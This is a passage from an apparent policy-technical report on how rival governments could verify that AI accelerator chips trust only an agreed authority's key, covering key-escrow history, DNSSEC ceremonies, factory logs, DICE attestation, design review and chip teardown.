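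A representative of the programming facility ran the equipment while the officers watched, and the officers were not allowed to program chips themselves. If one officer had to leave and no colleague from the same agency remained, everybody left and the officers double-locked the room. At the end they recorded the range of serial numbers and took the original logs home. *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption* (Oldehoeft, 1994) states that programming began in October 1993 and that by March 1994 the agencies held keys for 17,000 chips. The equipment programmed about 120 chips an hour, so that number would take about 142 hours.

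So two agencies could attend production runs and both contribute to the keys, at least for thousands of chips. But the officers had to trust the workstation's software, which the government had not yet put under formal change control. They also could not notice a flaw in the design. The researcher Matt Blaze found that the data field that gave police access had only a 16-bit checksum, so a computer could find, in about 42 minutes, a fake field that the chip would accept.

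Denning, an outside reviewer of the scheme, and Smid, its manager, said they did not assess how well the safeguards worked. Both agencies also belonged to the same government, and their officers were there to ensure it had a copy of every key, which is roughly the opposite of what an international witness would want.

The government planned to automate much of the process. At the 1994 workshop, somebody asked whether the agencies would still need to attend in the final phase and was told that nobody knew yet. The question soon stopped mattering, because Clipper was defunct by 1996 and only one AT&T product ever used it, according to Crypto Museum. Crypto Museum also gives the initial price as $16 for a blank chip and $26 for a programmed one. Even if programming cost several times that $10 difference, it would be small compared with the price of an AI accelerator.

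### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into network addresses, and its DNSSEC extension adds signatures so that computers can check the answers. The signatures lead back to one root key. It is the nearest existing counterpart to the authority's key because software around the world trusts its public half in advance. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, uses the private half at formal ceremonies.

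Verisign, the company that prepares the keys for signing, sends them over a month or two before each ceremony, and the signatures cover the next calendar quarter. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) lists the participants as staff of both organisations, representatives of the wider internet community, outside auditors and occasional guests. One purpose of the ceremony is to let them all see what happens. IANA, the arm of ICANN that runs the ceremonies, publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs through *DNSSEC Information*. Richardson adds that the pieces needed to use the key are on smartcards in a vault, and that trusted people hold keys to the vault. The vault once failed to open and somebody had to drill it, which he counts as a point in its favour because a burglar would also have to drill it and couldn't do so quietly.

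Replacing the DNS root zone's key is slow. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains that the operators generated a new key in 2023 but had to retire it because the hardware security modules protecting it had reached the end of their support. They moved to another vendor's modules and generated a replacement in 2024, which appeared in the root zone in January 2025. ICANN scheduled it to take over on 11 October 2026, and by July 2026 more than 95% of the reporting resolvers (servers that look up names) had adopted it. Resolvers can learn a new key by seeing it published for 30 days, but a chip with its key in the mask cannot, so the authority would have to plan for chips that outlast the modules protecting its signing key.

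The ceremonies give outsiders good reason to believe that ICANN uses the private key only as announced. They don't cover the step that matters most here, putting the public key into a device, which each software maker does alone. The authority would need a similar ceremony for its own signing key and separate witnesses at the factories. Some of those witnesses could perhaps watch by video, since ICANN relied on remote attendance at its ceremonies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

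### Audits of SIM and payment-key sites

Factories also load secret keys into SIM cards and payment terminals, and their customers rely mostly on audits. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, accredits plants that write keys into SIM cards, and the payment card industry has security requirements for sites that load keys into terminals. Outsiders usually see at most a certificate, so little public evidence exists on what the auditors find or miss.

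These audits also address a different danger. A SIM card shares a secret with the operator's network, so auditors look for ways somebody could steal it. The authority's key hash is public, and the danger is that the factory will add another key. A site could protect its secrets perfectly and still write an undeclared key into chips on its owner's instructions.

### What the authority could do at the factory

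The lightest option is to audit the site. Inspectors would visit a few times a year, compare the installed test programs with the approved versions, check that the number of certificates the signing module has issued matches the number of chips shipped, and test some finished chips. This wouldn't slow production, and it would catch carelessness and many thefts. It would be weak against a chipmaker acting with its government's support, because the chipmaker could load a different test program the day after the visit.

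Attending every run closes that gap but takes a lot of staff time. Keeping two officers on duty around the clock at one test floor takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs before holidays. Nvidia's order of 300,000 H20 chips would have taken a Clipper-style machine 2,500 hours, or more than a hundred days of continuous work. Modern factories test many chips at once, which shortens the run but gives each officer more to watch. Officers would also learn production volumes and failure rates, which chipmakers guard closely. And unless the authority controls the test program and has its own means of reading the chips, its officers would know little more than the Clipper officers did.

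The most demanding option is for the authority to operate the programming station. Its own machine would write the key hash, lock the fuses, read them back and sign a record, so the authority would not have to rely on what the chipmaker's machine displayed. The idea isn't far-fetched, since OpenTitan's server is designed to be trusted equipment in a building that the equipment's owner doesn't trust. Richardson notes that production managers worry about assembly lines waiting for a certificate, and they would worry more about a foreign machine that could stop the line.

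If the authority ran the station, it would also come under suspicion, because it could write another key hash or keep any device secrets the station handled. The chipmaker would therefore need to read back the fuses too before accepting each chip, and the chips should generate their own secrets.

A narrow role for the authority's station looks like the best compromise. The station would only write the hash, lock every key slot and sign the record, and audits would cover the rest of the site. This leaves a gap before the authority's step, when the tester already has an unlocked chip, and another after it, when the chipmaker fills in the vendor-specific fields. The authority could close the second gap by doing its step last, but it still couldn't read the secret fields.

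### A published fingerprint and a log for each chip

A government with nobody at the factory can still check much of this later, if the authority publishes its key fingerprint beforehand and the factory keeps a signed log. In 2024, IANA released data for checking a new DNSSEC root key planned for use from 2026, and encouraged software makers to start distributing it. The authority could likewise publish its public key, and the exact hash that the fuses should contain, months before the first chip is made.

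A useful log entry would hold the chip's identifier, the key hashes and lifecycle state read back from the chip, a note of which fuse groups are locked, the hash of the test program, and the chip's public identity key. OpenTitan's identifier has 256 bits, half of which can record the wafer lot and the die's position on the wafer. The entry would leave out the tokens and the device secret. Both the chipmaker's station and the authority's station would sign the entry. Each entry would also contain the hash of the one before, so anyone who altered or deleted an entry would break the chain from that point on. If the authority published the latest hash every day, the factory couldn't rebuild the chain unnoticed.

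Storage is no obstacle. The quantum-resistant signature on a Caliptra certificate takes 4,627 bytes, so an entry might need 10 or 20 kilobytes, and at 10 kilobytes each the log for 300,000 chips would take up 3 gigabytes. A buyer, or a government that never sent a witness, could then check a chip like this:

1. Read the chip's identifier and find its entry.
2. Verify both signatures, and follow the chain of hashes to one that the authority published.
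3. Compute the hash of the authority's published key and compare it with the value in the entry.
4. Read the chip's fuses again and compare them with the entry. A new value in a key slot means that somebody wrote to the fuses after the factory signed the log.

The log records only what the stations reported, so if the test program put an undeclared key in a secret field, both signatures would be valid and the entry would be misleading. A factory could also make chips off the record, so the log should account for every die on every wafer, including the failures. Caliptra helps a little, because a tester can put a failed chip into a permanent scrap state without a password, and the log can note that. OpenTitan's server has to hold messages when its network connection drops, so some entries would arrive late. Numbering the entries would let a reader tell a late one from a missing one.

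A forger could copy a logged chip's identifier into a different chip, so the log entry also needs the chip's public identity key. Only the logged chip should hold the matching private key.

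## What can a chip prove about its keys when it first boots?

A buyer can test whether a chip holds the private key that matches its log entry by sending the chip a random number to sign. In attestation, the chip also signs a statement about its identity, code and settings, and a remote party, called the verifier, checks the statement. If it also covers the keys that the boot ROM trusts, a government could check remotely, as often as it liked, whether a chip carries the authority's key.

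### From a device secret to a signed reply

Caliptra and OpenTitan both base their attestation on DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. DICE starts from the device secret, which differs from chip to chip and which only the first code to run can use. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a public set of rules for applying the scheme, has the boot ROM do the following at every start:

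1. It hashes the next piece of code and gathers the settings that affect security. Engineers call the results measurements.
2. It feeds the measurements and the device secret into a one-way function, which produces a boot secret specific to this chip running this code.
3. It derives a key pair, the device key, from the device secret. It then blocks all access to the device secret until the next reset.
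4. It derives another key pair, the boot key, from the boot secret. It signs a certificate for the boot key with the device key, and the certificate lists the measurements.
5. It erases the private half of the device key and starts the next code, handing over the boot secret and the certificate.

The same inputs always give the same output, so an unchanged chip gets the same keys at every start. If someone alters the firmware, its hash changes, and the boot secret and boot key change with it, so the altered code never receives the old boot key. It also can't rewrite its own certificate, because the boot ROM erased the private device key before starting it. Each later stage can repeat the procedure with the boot secret in place of the device secret, so the certificates form a chain.

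The rest is an exchange between the verifier and the chip:

1. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs that number and its measurements with a key at the end of the chain, and returns the signature and the certificates.
3. The verifier follows the certificates back to a root certificate that it already trusts, checking each signature on the way.
4. It checks that the reply contains its own random number, so that nobody can pass off a recording of an earlier reply.
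5. It compares the measurements with the values it expects.

Caliptra boots and generates its certificate chain in less than 200 milliseconds, according to the July 2025 revision of CHIPS Alliance's main specification. A verifier could therefore ask for a fresh report at every boot.

### The field that covers the trusted keys

Google's profile gives a formula for the boot secret:

boot secret = KDF(device secret, H(code + configuration + authority + mode + hidden))

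H is a hash function, KDF is the one-way function, and the plus signs mean joining values end to end. The mode is one byte and the other four inputs are 64 bytes each, so H takes 257 bytes of input.

The relevant input here is the authority input, a hash of whichever keys the boot ROM accepts. These are normally the chipmaker's keys, and "authority" doesn't refer to an international body. Many chips can compute the hash from a value in their fuses. A chip that doesn't check signatures must report 64 zero bytes. If a chip can choose among several keys, the authority input "must represent all of them", and the key it used for this boot goes into the configuration input.

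Google chose this rule for convenience, because chips also derive storage keys from the authority input, and those keys should survive a change of signing key. An international agreement needs the same rule because it makes a chip report every key it could use, not only the one it used. The certificate has to include the authority hash, so a verifier can compare it with a value computed from the published keys.

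A toy hash shows how the comparison works. Suppose the chipmaker's public key is 17 and the authority's is 42. The hash starts at 7. For each key in turn, it multiplies the current value by 31, adds the key, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. For the published keys, this gives 7 × 31 + 17 = 234, then 234 × 31 + 42 = 7,296, which leaves a remainder of 317.

| What the chip does | Value in the certificate | Result of the comparison with 317 |
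|---|---|---|
| Trusts 17 and 42, as published | 317 | Match |
| Trusts 17 and a lookalike, 43 | 318 | Mismatch |
| Trusts 17, 42 and an extra key, 58, and includes all three in the hash | 912 | Mismatch |
| Trusts 17 and 42 but hashes them in the opposite order | 70 | Mismatch, though the keys are correct |
| Trusts 17, 42 and 58 but leaves 58 out of the hash | 317 | Match, though the chip has a shadow key |

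If the boot ROM includes an extra key in the hash, the verifier detects the change immediately. The verifier can't tell from 912 which key is new or who holds it, but the profile has an optional field where the chipmaker can list what went into the hash. An agreement should make that field compulsory and fix the order and format of the keys, since a harmless difference in either raises the same alarm as a hostile change.

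The last row is the main weakness, because the chipmaker wrote the boot ROM that computes the value. The field still helps, because reviewers now have something specific to check in the code, namely whether every key it accepts also goes into the hash.

The mode input can be not configured, normal, debug or recovery. Normal mode means that the chip has disabled its debug ports and any development keys, so a verifier should reject any other mode. The hidden input does not appear in any certificate. Google intends it for uses such as a secret that changes with the chip's owner, and advises against using it in the first stage, which is in hardware. It only affects key derivation and can't approve code, but an agreement should still forbid it at that stage so that verifiers don't have to wonder whether it was used.

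### What Caliptra and OpenTitan report

In Caliptra, the boot ROM derives three identities in turn. The initial identity depends on the device secret, and the chipmaker's device identity certificate covers it. The local identity also depends on random values that an owner can write into fuses after delivery. The firmware identity depends on the first replaceable code and the chip's security state.

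The firmware identity certificate contains a SHA-384 hash of nine items, including the lifecycle state, whether debug access is locked, the vendor key hash and the owner key hash. A verifier who knows the expected values can compute the hash and compare it with the one in the certificate. A mismatch shows that at least one item is wrong but not which one, although the certificate separately flags an open debug port.

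Another of the nine items records whether the owner's key hash is in the fuses. This partly addresses a problem from the Caliptra fuse map, where a command can install an owner key hash from outside the fuses. If the authority took the owner's place, verifiers could reject any chip whose owner hash did not come from the fuses.

Caliptra has sixteen vendor slots, but the security block receives the vendor hash from only one of them. As the specification describes it, the certificate would not show a hash stored in another slot until the chip selected that slot. Google's rule would call for a value covering all sixteen. A chipmaker could add one, because the security block accepts up to eight extra measurements before it loads firmware, and the control unit could use one of these for a hash of all the slots. Filling an empty slot after delivery would then change the next report. Reviewers would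 also have to read the control unit's boot ROM to confirm that it hashes every slot.

OpenTitan ties the chip's identity more tightly to its contents. The chip derives its first key from a root secret, a hash of the boot ROM, the lifecycle and debug states, and a hash of the one-time memory image. If somebody wrote a new key hash into the measured memory after the factory issued the chip's certificate, the chip's identity key would change and no longer match the certificate. The verifier would notice this without knowing what the memory should contain. A hidden key that was already there when the factory issued the certificate would cause no such change.

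The certificate format determines whether the verifier also receives the individual measurements. In OpenTitan's *Software APIs*, the function that builds the device certificate takes hashes of four areas of one-time memory, two of which are named for the creator's code-signing keys and their state. The version for another certificate format, CWT, discards all four hashes. Two chips with identical silicon could therefore give a verifier quite different evidence, so an agreement would have to specify the certificate format too.

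### Who certifies the chip

A verifier trusts a chip's report because a certificate signed by the chipmaker shows that the report's signing key belongs to a genuine chip. Caliptra's specification has the chipmaker's own certificate issuer sign the initial identity, and OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* gives the chip's creator the same role. But under an international agreement the chipmaker is one of the parties in doubt, so this reasoning is circular.

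A dishonest chipmaker could exploit this in two ways without breaking any cryptography. It could build real chips with a shadow key that the boot ROM leaves out of the report, or with a hidden circuit that alters the measurements, and certify them like any others. It could also certify a key held by a program that only imitates a chip and sends whatever report the verifier would accept.

An honest chipmaker's certificate is not conclusive either, since researchers have extracted attestation keys from some commercial systems.

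### A certificate from the authority

The authority could reduce this circularity by issuing its own certificate for each chip. A draft from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, describes a similar scheme in which an organisation other than the chipmaker, such as a data-centre operator, issues a certificate for a device's identity key. Verifiers can then follow the certificate chain to that organisation's root instead of the chipmaker's. A device can have several such issuers at once, and each verifier chooses which chain to request.

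If verifiers required both the chipmaker's and the authority's certificate chains, the chipmaker could not create an acceptable identity alone. Software impersonating a chip would need the authority's signature, and so would a chip that the factory made without recording it. Someone who stole the chipmaker's certificate-signing key could not use it to forge the authority's certificates.

According to the draft, an organisation has to trust the chipmaker's certificates when it issues its own, though it may have other evidence too. An authority that signed remotely, months after manufacture, would therefore add little to the chipmaker's signature. If it signed during provisioning, with its own station connected to the chip, it would know that the key belonged to a physical chip and what the readable fuses contained.

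The authority would also have to decide which of the chip's keys to certify. A certificate for the initial identity would last for the life of the chip but would not depend on the chip's settings. A certificate for the firmware identity would stop matching if anyone changed the first firmware stage or the key hashes that it depends on. The draft calls this deactivation and says the certificate works again if the old value returns. Someone who changed a setting and restored it between two checks would therefore leave no trace in the certificate.

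The stricter choice would also mean more work, because every update to the first firmware stage would give every chip a new firmware identity. An order the size of Nvidia's 300,000 H20s would need 300,000 new certificates after each update. The authority could automate this, but it would first have to collect and check a report from each chip.

Caliptra's local identity is a reasonable compromise. It survives firmware updates, and it depends on random values that the owner can add after delivery, so a copy of the device secret kept at the factory is no longer enough to impersonate the chip. This works only if the first registration is sound, because CHIPS Alliance warns that someone with a stolen device secret could try to register a false local identity at that point. After registering the true identity, the owner should refuse any other for the same chip.

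OpenTitan also allows the chip to sign its own certificate, in which case the verifier looks up the chip's public key in a trustworthy registry of devices. The signed factory log could serve as that registry, and the verifier would then not need the chipmaker's certificate.

In either arrangement, the authority certifies which chip is replying. A chip whose boot ROM leaves a shadow key out of its report would get the certificate as easily as one that reports all its keys, unless reviewers had already found the omission.

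The Open Compute Project's draft is also unfinished. Its sections on requesting and issuing certificates are largely placeholders, and it leaves certificate revocation to others.

### Refusal tests

Testers don't have to rely on a chip's own report to find out whether it enforces the two-signature rule. They can offer it firmware and watch what it runs. Starting from an official release that both parties have signed, a useful set of tests would be:

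1. Offer the release unchanged. The chip must run it, since otherwise a broken chip that rejected everything would pass all the other tests.
2. Remove the authority's signature. The chip must refuse.
3. Remove the chipmaker's signature and keep the authority's. The chip must refuse.
4. Replace the authority's signature with a valid one from a key that the testers generated. This catches a chip that checks that a signature is correct but not whose it is.
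5. Change one bit of the code and leave both signatures alone. The chip must refuse.
6. Offer an older release that the parties have withdrawn. Both signatures are still valid, so only the version check can stop it.

Testers could do most of this on a chip bought anywhere, without the chipmaker's help. They would catch wiring mistakes, a control unit that copies the wrong slot, and a test version of the boot ROM left in a production chip. If attestation showed the same boot ROM and key hashes in other chips, the results would apply to them too, to the extent that the attestation was accurate.

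The tests can't rule out a shadow key, because only its holder can sign code that would reveal it. Running more tests doesn't help. A thousand random trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but the holder of a hidden key doesn't pick keys at random and would succeed every time. A hidden check might also stay off until the chip entered a lifecycle state or received a command that no tester had thought to try.

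### What Nvidia and AMD accelerators attest today

Nvidia introduced attestation for its accelerators with the generation that includes the H100. It is part of a mode that protects customers' data on rented machines, so the design treats the data-centre operator as the possible attacker and assumes Nvidia is honest. Much of the design is proprietary, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the H100 and comparing it with patents and public talks.

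Each H100 has its own identity key in fuses. The chip combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key, much as DICE does. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates to Nvidia's root and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them. The chip then signs a report with 64 records, each containing a hash of a component such as firmware or configuration. The verifier compares the hashes with reference files that Nvidia signs and publishes.

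A successful check therefore shows that a chip certified by Nvidia is running firmware released by Nvidia. It doesn't show whose signatures the chip would accept. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 detailed results available to a verifier. They cover the certificates, the random number, the match with the reference files, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled, but none of them is a hash of the trusted keys. One of the 64 records might cover such a hash, though the list doesn't identify it. The H100 must store a hash of the trusted keys or something similar, because its firmware package includes public keys that the chip has to check against a stored value.

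Gu and colleagues learned little more by probing the chip from outside. They read about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100 in its protected mode, and only 1,042 returned a value other than zero or an error code. A zero could mean that an address was unused or blocked, and Nvidia hasn't documented what most registers do. The researchers also couldn't determine which of two internal processors produces the attestation report, because an Nvidia talk named one and Nvidia's patents name the other.

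The newer Blackwell chips still depend on the maker in the same way, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) likewise notes that Nvidia's scheme requires trust in the vendor's keys. Using another company's verifier doesn't remove that dependence. Intel's service can check Nvidia reports with its own software, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

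A certificate from the authority would not work with today's products. NVIDIA (2026) says the external security chips in its systems carry certificates under its own root, and that it doesn't support anyone else's. That could change, since an Nvidia employee contributed to the Open Compute Project's draft.

AMD gives less detail. In its brochure for the MI350 series, it advertises secure boot and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation". In a white paper on the newer MI455X, it describes a security block in the silicon and support for SPDM, an industry standard for exchanging certificates and measurements between devices. Neither document lists what the chip measures. The DICE label doesn't show this either, because the Trusted Computing Group lets designers choose the inputs. The authority field is compulsory only under narrower rules such as Google's. CHIPS Alliance counts AMD's server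 chips among the products committed to Caliptra, whose certificates cover the vendor key hash, but AMD's descriptions of these two accelerators don't mention Caliptra.

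## How would inspectors know what the chip is supposed to contain?

Refusal tests and signed boot reports can both miss a shadow key, so inspectors have to study the design and then check that the silicon matches it. They check the silicon by comparing a sample chip with the reference layout, the approved drawing of the chip's layers. But if the chipmaker drew a shadow key into the reference layout, every chip would contain the key and still match.

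Inspectors therefore need grounds for trusting the layout. An AI accelerator's layout contains billions of shapes, and nobody could spot a key by looking at them. But people can read the source code the layout is generated from, so the practical approach is to review that code and then check every step that turns it into the layout.

### From source code to layout

The design takes four forms:

1. Source code. Engineers describe the circuit in a language such as SystemVerilog, which sets out what each small store of bits should hold after each tick of the clock.
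2. Netlist. A synthesis program turns the source into a list of logic gates and the connections between them.
3. Reference layout. Another program places the gates on the die, using cells that the foundry has already drawn, and routes the wires.
4. Boot ROM image. A compiler turns the boot ROM's own source code into a string of bits, which the chipmaker adds to the layout as a pattern.

A reviewer looking for shadow keys in the source would trace every path by which firmware can start or a debug port can open, and list each key or password on those paths. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* shows what a declared list can look like. It names three kinds of key (test, development and production) and the lifecycle states in which each works. Only the production keys work on a chip in a production state. Reviewers can check that table against the code that enforces it.

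Reading the design's source code would take a long time. By OpenTitan's own count, the project has more than 446,000 lines of SystemVerilog, including the code that tests the design. One person reading 1,000 lines a day would need about two working years, and an accelerator is a much bigger design.

Equivalence checking tests whether the netlist matches the source. Suppose the source contains the rule accept = A AND B, where A is 1 if the chipmaker's signature is valid and B is 1 if the authority's is. The synthesis program might build this from a NAND gate, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, followed by an inverter. The checker treats the two versions as formulas and searches for an input that gives them different outputs. If it proves that none exists, the netlist behaves as the source describes for every input, including those no tester would think to try.

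Suppose someone has changed the netlist to accept = (A AND B) OR K, where K is 1 when the firmware matches a hidden key. Refusal tests would never turn K on. The checker would find the case A = 0, B = 0, K = 1 and report a mismatch. But if the chipmaker had put K in the source, the source and the netlist would both contain it and the check would pass.

Equivalence checking also leaves some circuits unchecked. Chipmakers add test circuits after synthesis and usually run the checker with test mode switched off, so the comparison misses anything that works only in test mode. Inspectors would have to review those circuits separately. Bought-in parts such as fuse memory often arrive as finished layouts with no source code, and the checker does not check what is inside them.

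To check the step from netlist to layout, another program works out the transistors and wires from the drawn shapes and compares them with the netlist. It needs the foundry's files describing the circuit inside each cell. Any of these programs could contain flaws or backdoors. Most of the leading ones come from American companies, so a Chinese inspector would probably want to repeat the checks with a Chinese tool.

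Inspectors would need a different check for the boot ROM, a reproducible build. Two parties compile the same source with the same version of the compiler, and if they get identical bits, the image came from that source. A mismatch is harder to interpret. Dasharo's *Reproducible build verification*, a guide to checking PC firmware, covers a case in which the released and rebuilt files have different hashes, and uses a second tool to find where they differ. Signatures and dates are common innocent causes. A boot ROM needs neither, so its builds should be easier to compare. OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls its build system "reproducible" but doesn't promise identical bits.

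Inspectors then have to find the rebuilt image in the layout, where it may look quite different. For example, Open Secura, a Google project that uses OpenTitan circuits, documents a ROM whose contents are scrambled with a fixed key. Inspectors would need that key to scramble the rebuilt image before comparing it with the layout.

### What independent reviewers have examined

The Open Compute Project's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (S.A.F.E.) is the nearest thing to a standing review system for data-centre chips. Large buyers used to commission their own audits of a device, and other customers did not benefit from the results. Microsoft and Google helped set up the programme so that one independent review could serve everybody, according to *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023).

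*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes a review in which the device maker gives reviewers its internal design documents and schematics, and access to its engineers. The reviewers write down the attacks they will consider, then work through up to three scopes: flaws in a component, flaws in how components interact, and physical attacks. The maker receives a detailed report and decides whether to publish a short one, which the reviewers can refuse to issue if the maker has told them too little.

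A review has no set standard for passing. The Open Compute Project published a separate set of device requirements, S.O.L.I.D., in January 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. An agreement could also require that a chip accept no key outside the declared list.

S.A.F.E. is mainly a firmware review. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026), a sales sheet from one of the reviewing firms, says a review of the circuit's source code should "ideally" accompany the physical tests. A shadow key in the circuits could therefore go undetected in a S.A.F.E. review.

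The fullest public example is the review of Caliptra that Microsoft commissioned from NCC Group. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants spent 30 person-days on the boot ROM and firmware. They made 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. By mid-October the developers had fixed all but one informational item, whose risk they accepted.

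One of the high-risk flaws would have had the same effect as a shadow key. The boot ROM shared a hash engine with the rest of the chip and had to lock the engine before using it, but a mistake in the locking code let the ROM continue while the rest of the chip still held the lock. A malicious circuit elsewhere in the chip could then have supplied the hash of a properly signed image while the ROM loaded a different one. Nothing suggests that anyone planted this flaw, but a planted one could look the same.

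The review did not cover the circuit source code, although the consultants referred to it where necessary and briefly checked the signature circuits. The firmware contained hundreds of passages where programmers had switched off some of the language's memory-safety checks, more than the consultants had time to read.

NCC Group's review also predates most of the features in the Caliptra fuse map. It examined code from August 2023, before version 1.0, while the control unit, the fuse controller and the debug-unlock keys arrived with version 2.0 in 2025. In a presentation that year, CHIPS Alliance claimed S.A.F.E. audits of the circuit source, boot ROM and firmware, but said the review of the control unit's software was still to come. Caliptra's circuits, boot ROM and firmware have separate version numbers, so inspectors would have to match each component's version to a review.

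There is less public evidence on accelerators. Bryankel names AMD as one of the first companies to prototype a short public audit, for its MI300X accelerator in 2023. No accelerator released in 2025 or 2026 seems to have had a similarly publicized review.

Recent reviews have covered related parts. AMD (2026) disclosed flaws that internal and outside auditors had found in its server processors, including one that could let a privileged attacker enable an on-chip debug interface, the sort of opening inspectors would look for. In October PUFsecurity (2026) announced S.A.F.E. "approval" for a security block that supplies fuse memory and device secrets to chips using Caliptra. That review tested the block's resistance to physical attack, not whether it has undisclosed functions.

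### What automated tools can find

Software can do some of the searching. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* describes VeriChat, a University of Florida system that answers questions about a design file and runs checking programs on it. The researchers hid a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a circuit, in a small part of an encryption unit. When the bytes DE, AD and BE arrived in sequence, the Trojan leaked the secret key through a status light, one bit at a time.

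VeriChat's checks flagged memory elements that the circuit didn't need, and a simulation with the trigger showed the leak. A formal check then proved that the design could reveal data it should keep private. But the researchers had planted the Trojan themselves, in a tiny circuit, and the simulation used the exact trigger. A three-byte trigger is also far easier to match by chance than a key, since random data would match it about once in 17 million tries.

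Another method looks for wires that almost never affect a circuit's output, because a hidden circuit has to stay inactive during testing. For example, in a circuit that compares eight bits with a stored value, flipping one input bit changes the output only if the other seven match, which happens for one input in 128. With 256 bits, it happens for one in 2²⁵⁵.

A tool that looks for rarely active circuits would flag both a comparison with the authority's own key hash and a comparison with a hidden one. Inspectors could then ask the chipmaker to account for each circuit the tool flags. The method would miss a hidden key in the boot ROM's code, because that code uses the processor's ordinary comparison circuit, which is in constant use.

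### Who is allowed to see the design

Inspectors can run these checks only if they have the source, the netlist and the layout, and chipmakers keep all three secret from competitors. The layout also contains the foundry's cells, whose dimensions reveal much about the foundry's manufacturing process. To show inspectors a full layout, Nvidia would probably need consent from TSMC and from any firm that had licensed blocks to it. Showing the design to Chinese inspectors might also require a US export licence.

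The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* aims to reduce "competitive objections" to sharing source code by keeping the full review report confidential and publishing a short one. This suits customers who trust the reviewing firm, but rival governments would need stronger assurance.

The simplest answer is to publish the design of the security block alone. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) announced that Nuvoton had begun making an OpenTitan chip with a "fully transparent" design, so a company can sell a chip whose security logic anyone can read. Publishing the block would not reveal the foundry's cells or the rest of an accelerator. The attack on Caliptra that NCC Group found came from outside the block, so inspectors would also need to see every circuit that can reset the block, feed it fuse values, load code into the control unit or open a debug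 port.

Inspectors could instead read the whole design at the chipmaker's offices and leave with only their conclusions. This protects secrets fairly well, but the chipmaker could show them a clean design and send a different one to the foundry. To prevent this, inspectors could compute the hash of the layout file themselves and compare it with the hash of the file that reaches the foundry. They would also need to run their own checking programs on computers they had reason to trust.

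A laboratory chosen jointly by the rival governments would have its own computers and more time, and it could repeat the work for each new chip. But a copy of the design would have to leave the company, and if it leaked, the company might never find out who was responsible. Countries with no staff at the laboratory would have to trust those that had some.

Neither of the last two arrangements seems to have a public precedent for an AI accelerator. The most promising combination is probably to publish the security block and let inspectors examine its surroundings and the layout at the chipmaker's offices. Most of the accelerator's trade secrets are elsewhere on the chip, but inspectors would have to confirm that nothing there could reach the block.

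### Adapting an existing design or starting afresh

Aarne and Petrie cite Dual_EC_DRBG as a reason to doubt even published designs. This random-number generator relied on two published constants, P and Q, and anyone who knew a secret number linking them could predict its output.

A simplified version with small numbers shows how. Let Q be 5 and P be 10, and keep only remainders after division by 23. If the generator's secret state is 7, it outputs the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17, and moves to a new state, the remainder of 10⁷, which is 14. With large numbers, an observer who saw only the output could not work out the new state. But P is the remainder of 5³, and someone who knows the exponent 3 can compute 17³ = 4,913, whose remainder is the new state, 14, and then predict every later output.

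Nobody could tell from the published standard whether anyone held the linking number. Reviewers of a chip should therefore ask where every constant came from. Anyone can check the origin of some constants, such as SHA-256's starting values, which come from the square roots of the first eight primes. A key hash can't be checked this way, so the chipmaker would have to produce the public key it was computed from.

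Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard based on existing technology, because that would be quick. They doubt that commercial designs would be good enough in the long run, because companies develop them in a hurry, for lower stakes and for buyers who can't judge their security. Their security functions may also be so closely tied to one company's processors that other makers couldn't copy them. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid many of these problems, though they have limited resources.

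The case for a new joint design is that partners who distrust each other would have to justify each choice as they made it, so a choice that served only one of them would stand out. The drawback is how long it would take. Google and its partners worked on OpenTitan for six years before production began, and rival governments would probably take longer.

Aarne and Petrie suggest using different approaches for different parts. Reviewers can check logic and firmware after the fact, so those could come from an existing design, while the tamper-proof enclosure may need a new joint one. (They also consider duplicate processors from rival blocs, so that neither has to trust the other's.)

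A root key depends on logic and firmware, which is a reason to adapt an open block. Caliptra is a politically awkward choice because four American companies settle its major technical disputes by a three-quarters vote. Its licence would let the authority maintain its own version, which the authority would need anyway to make the two-signature rule compulsory. Reviewers would then have to examine the changes and repeat the checks from netlist to layout for every chip model that used the block.

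## What can be seen by taking a finished chip apart?

Once inspectors trust a reference layout, they still have to check whether the factory followed it. The most direct way is to open a sample chip, photograph its circuits with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. This destroys the sample, so inspectors can do it to only some of the chips.

### From package to picture

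Most laboratories follow much the same steps, which Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) set out in *SoK*, a review of 187 papers on recovering a circuit from a finished part:

1. Open the package. Most packages are plastic, and acid removes them. Some advanced packages have a metal lid over several dies, which a milling machine can cut away.
2. Slice through one sample. The cut edge shows what each layer consists of and how thick it is, so the laboratory can choose how to remove it.
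3. Take a fresh sample and strip it down to the layer of interest with chemicals, polishing or a beam of ions. The surface must stay flat, and the operator has to stop at the right depth, because going too far damages the next layer.
4. Photograph the layer with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons over the surface and records the electrons that come back. Metal usually looks brighter than the insulation around it.
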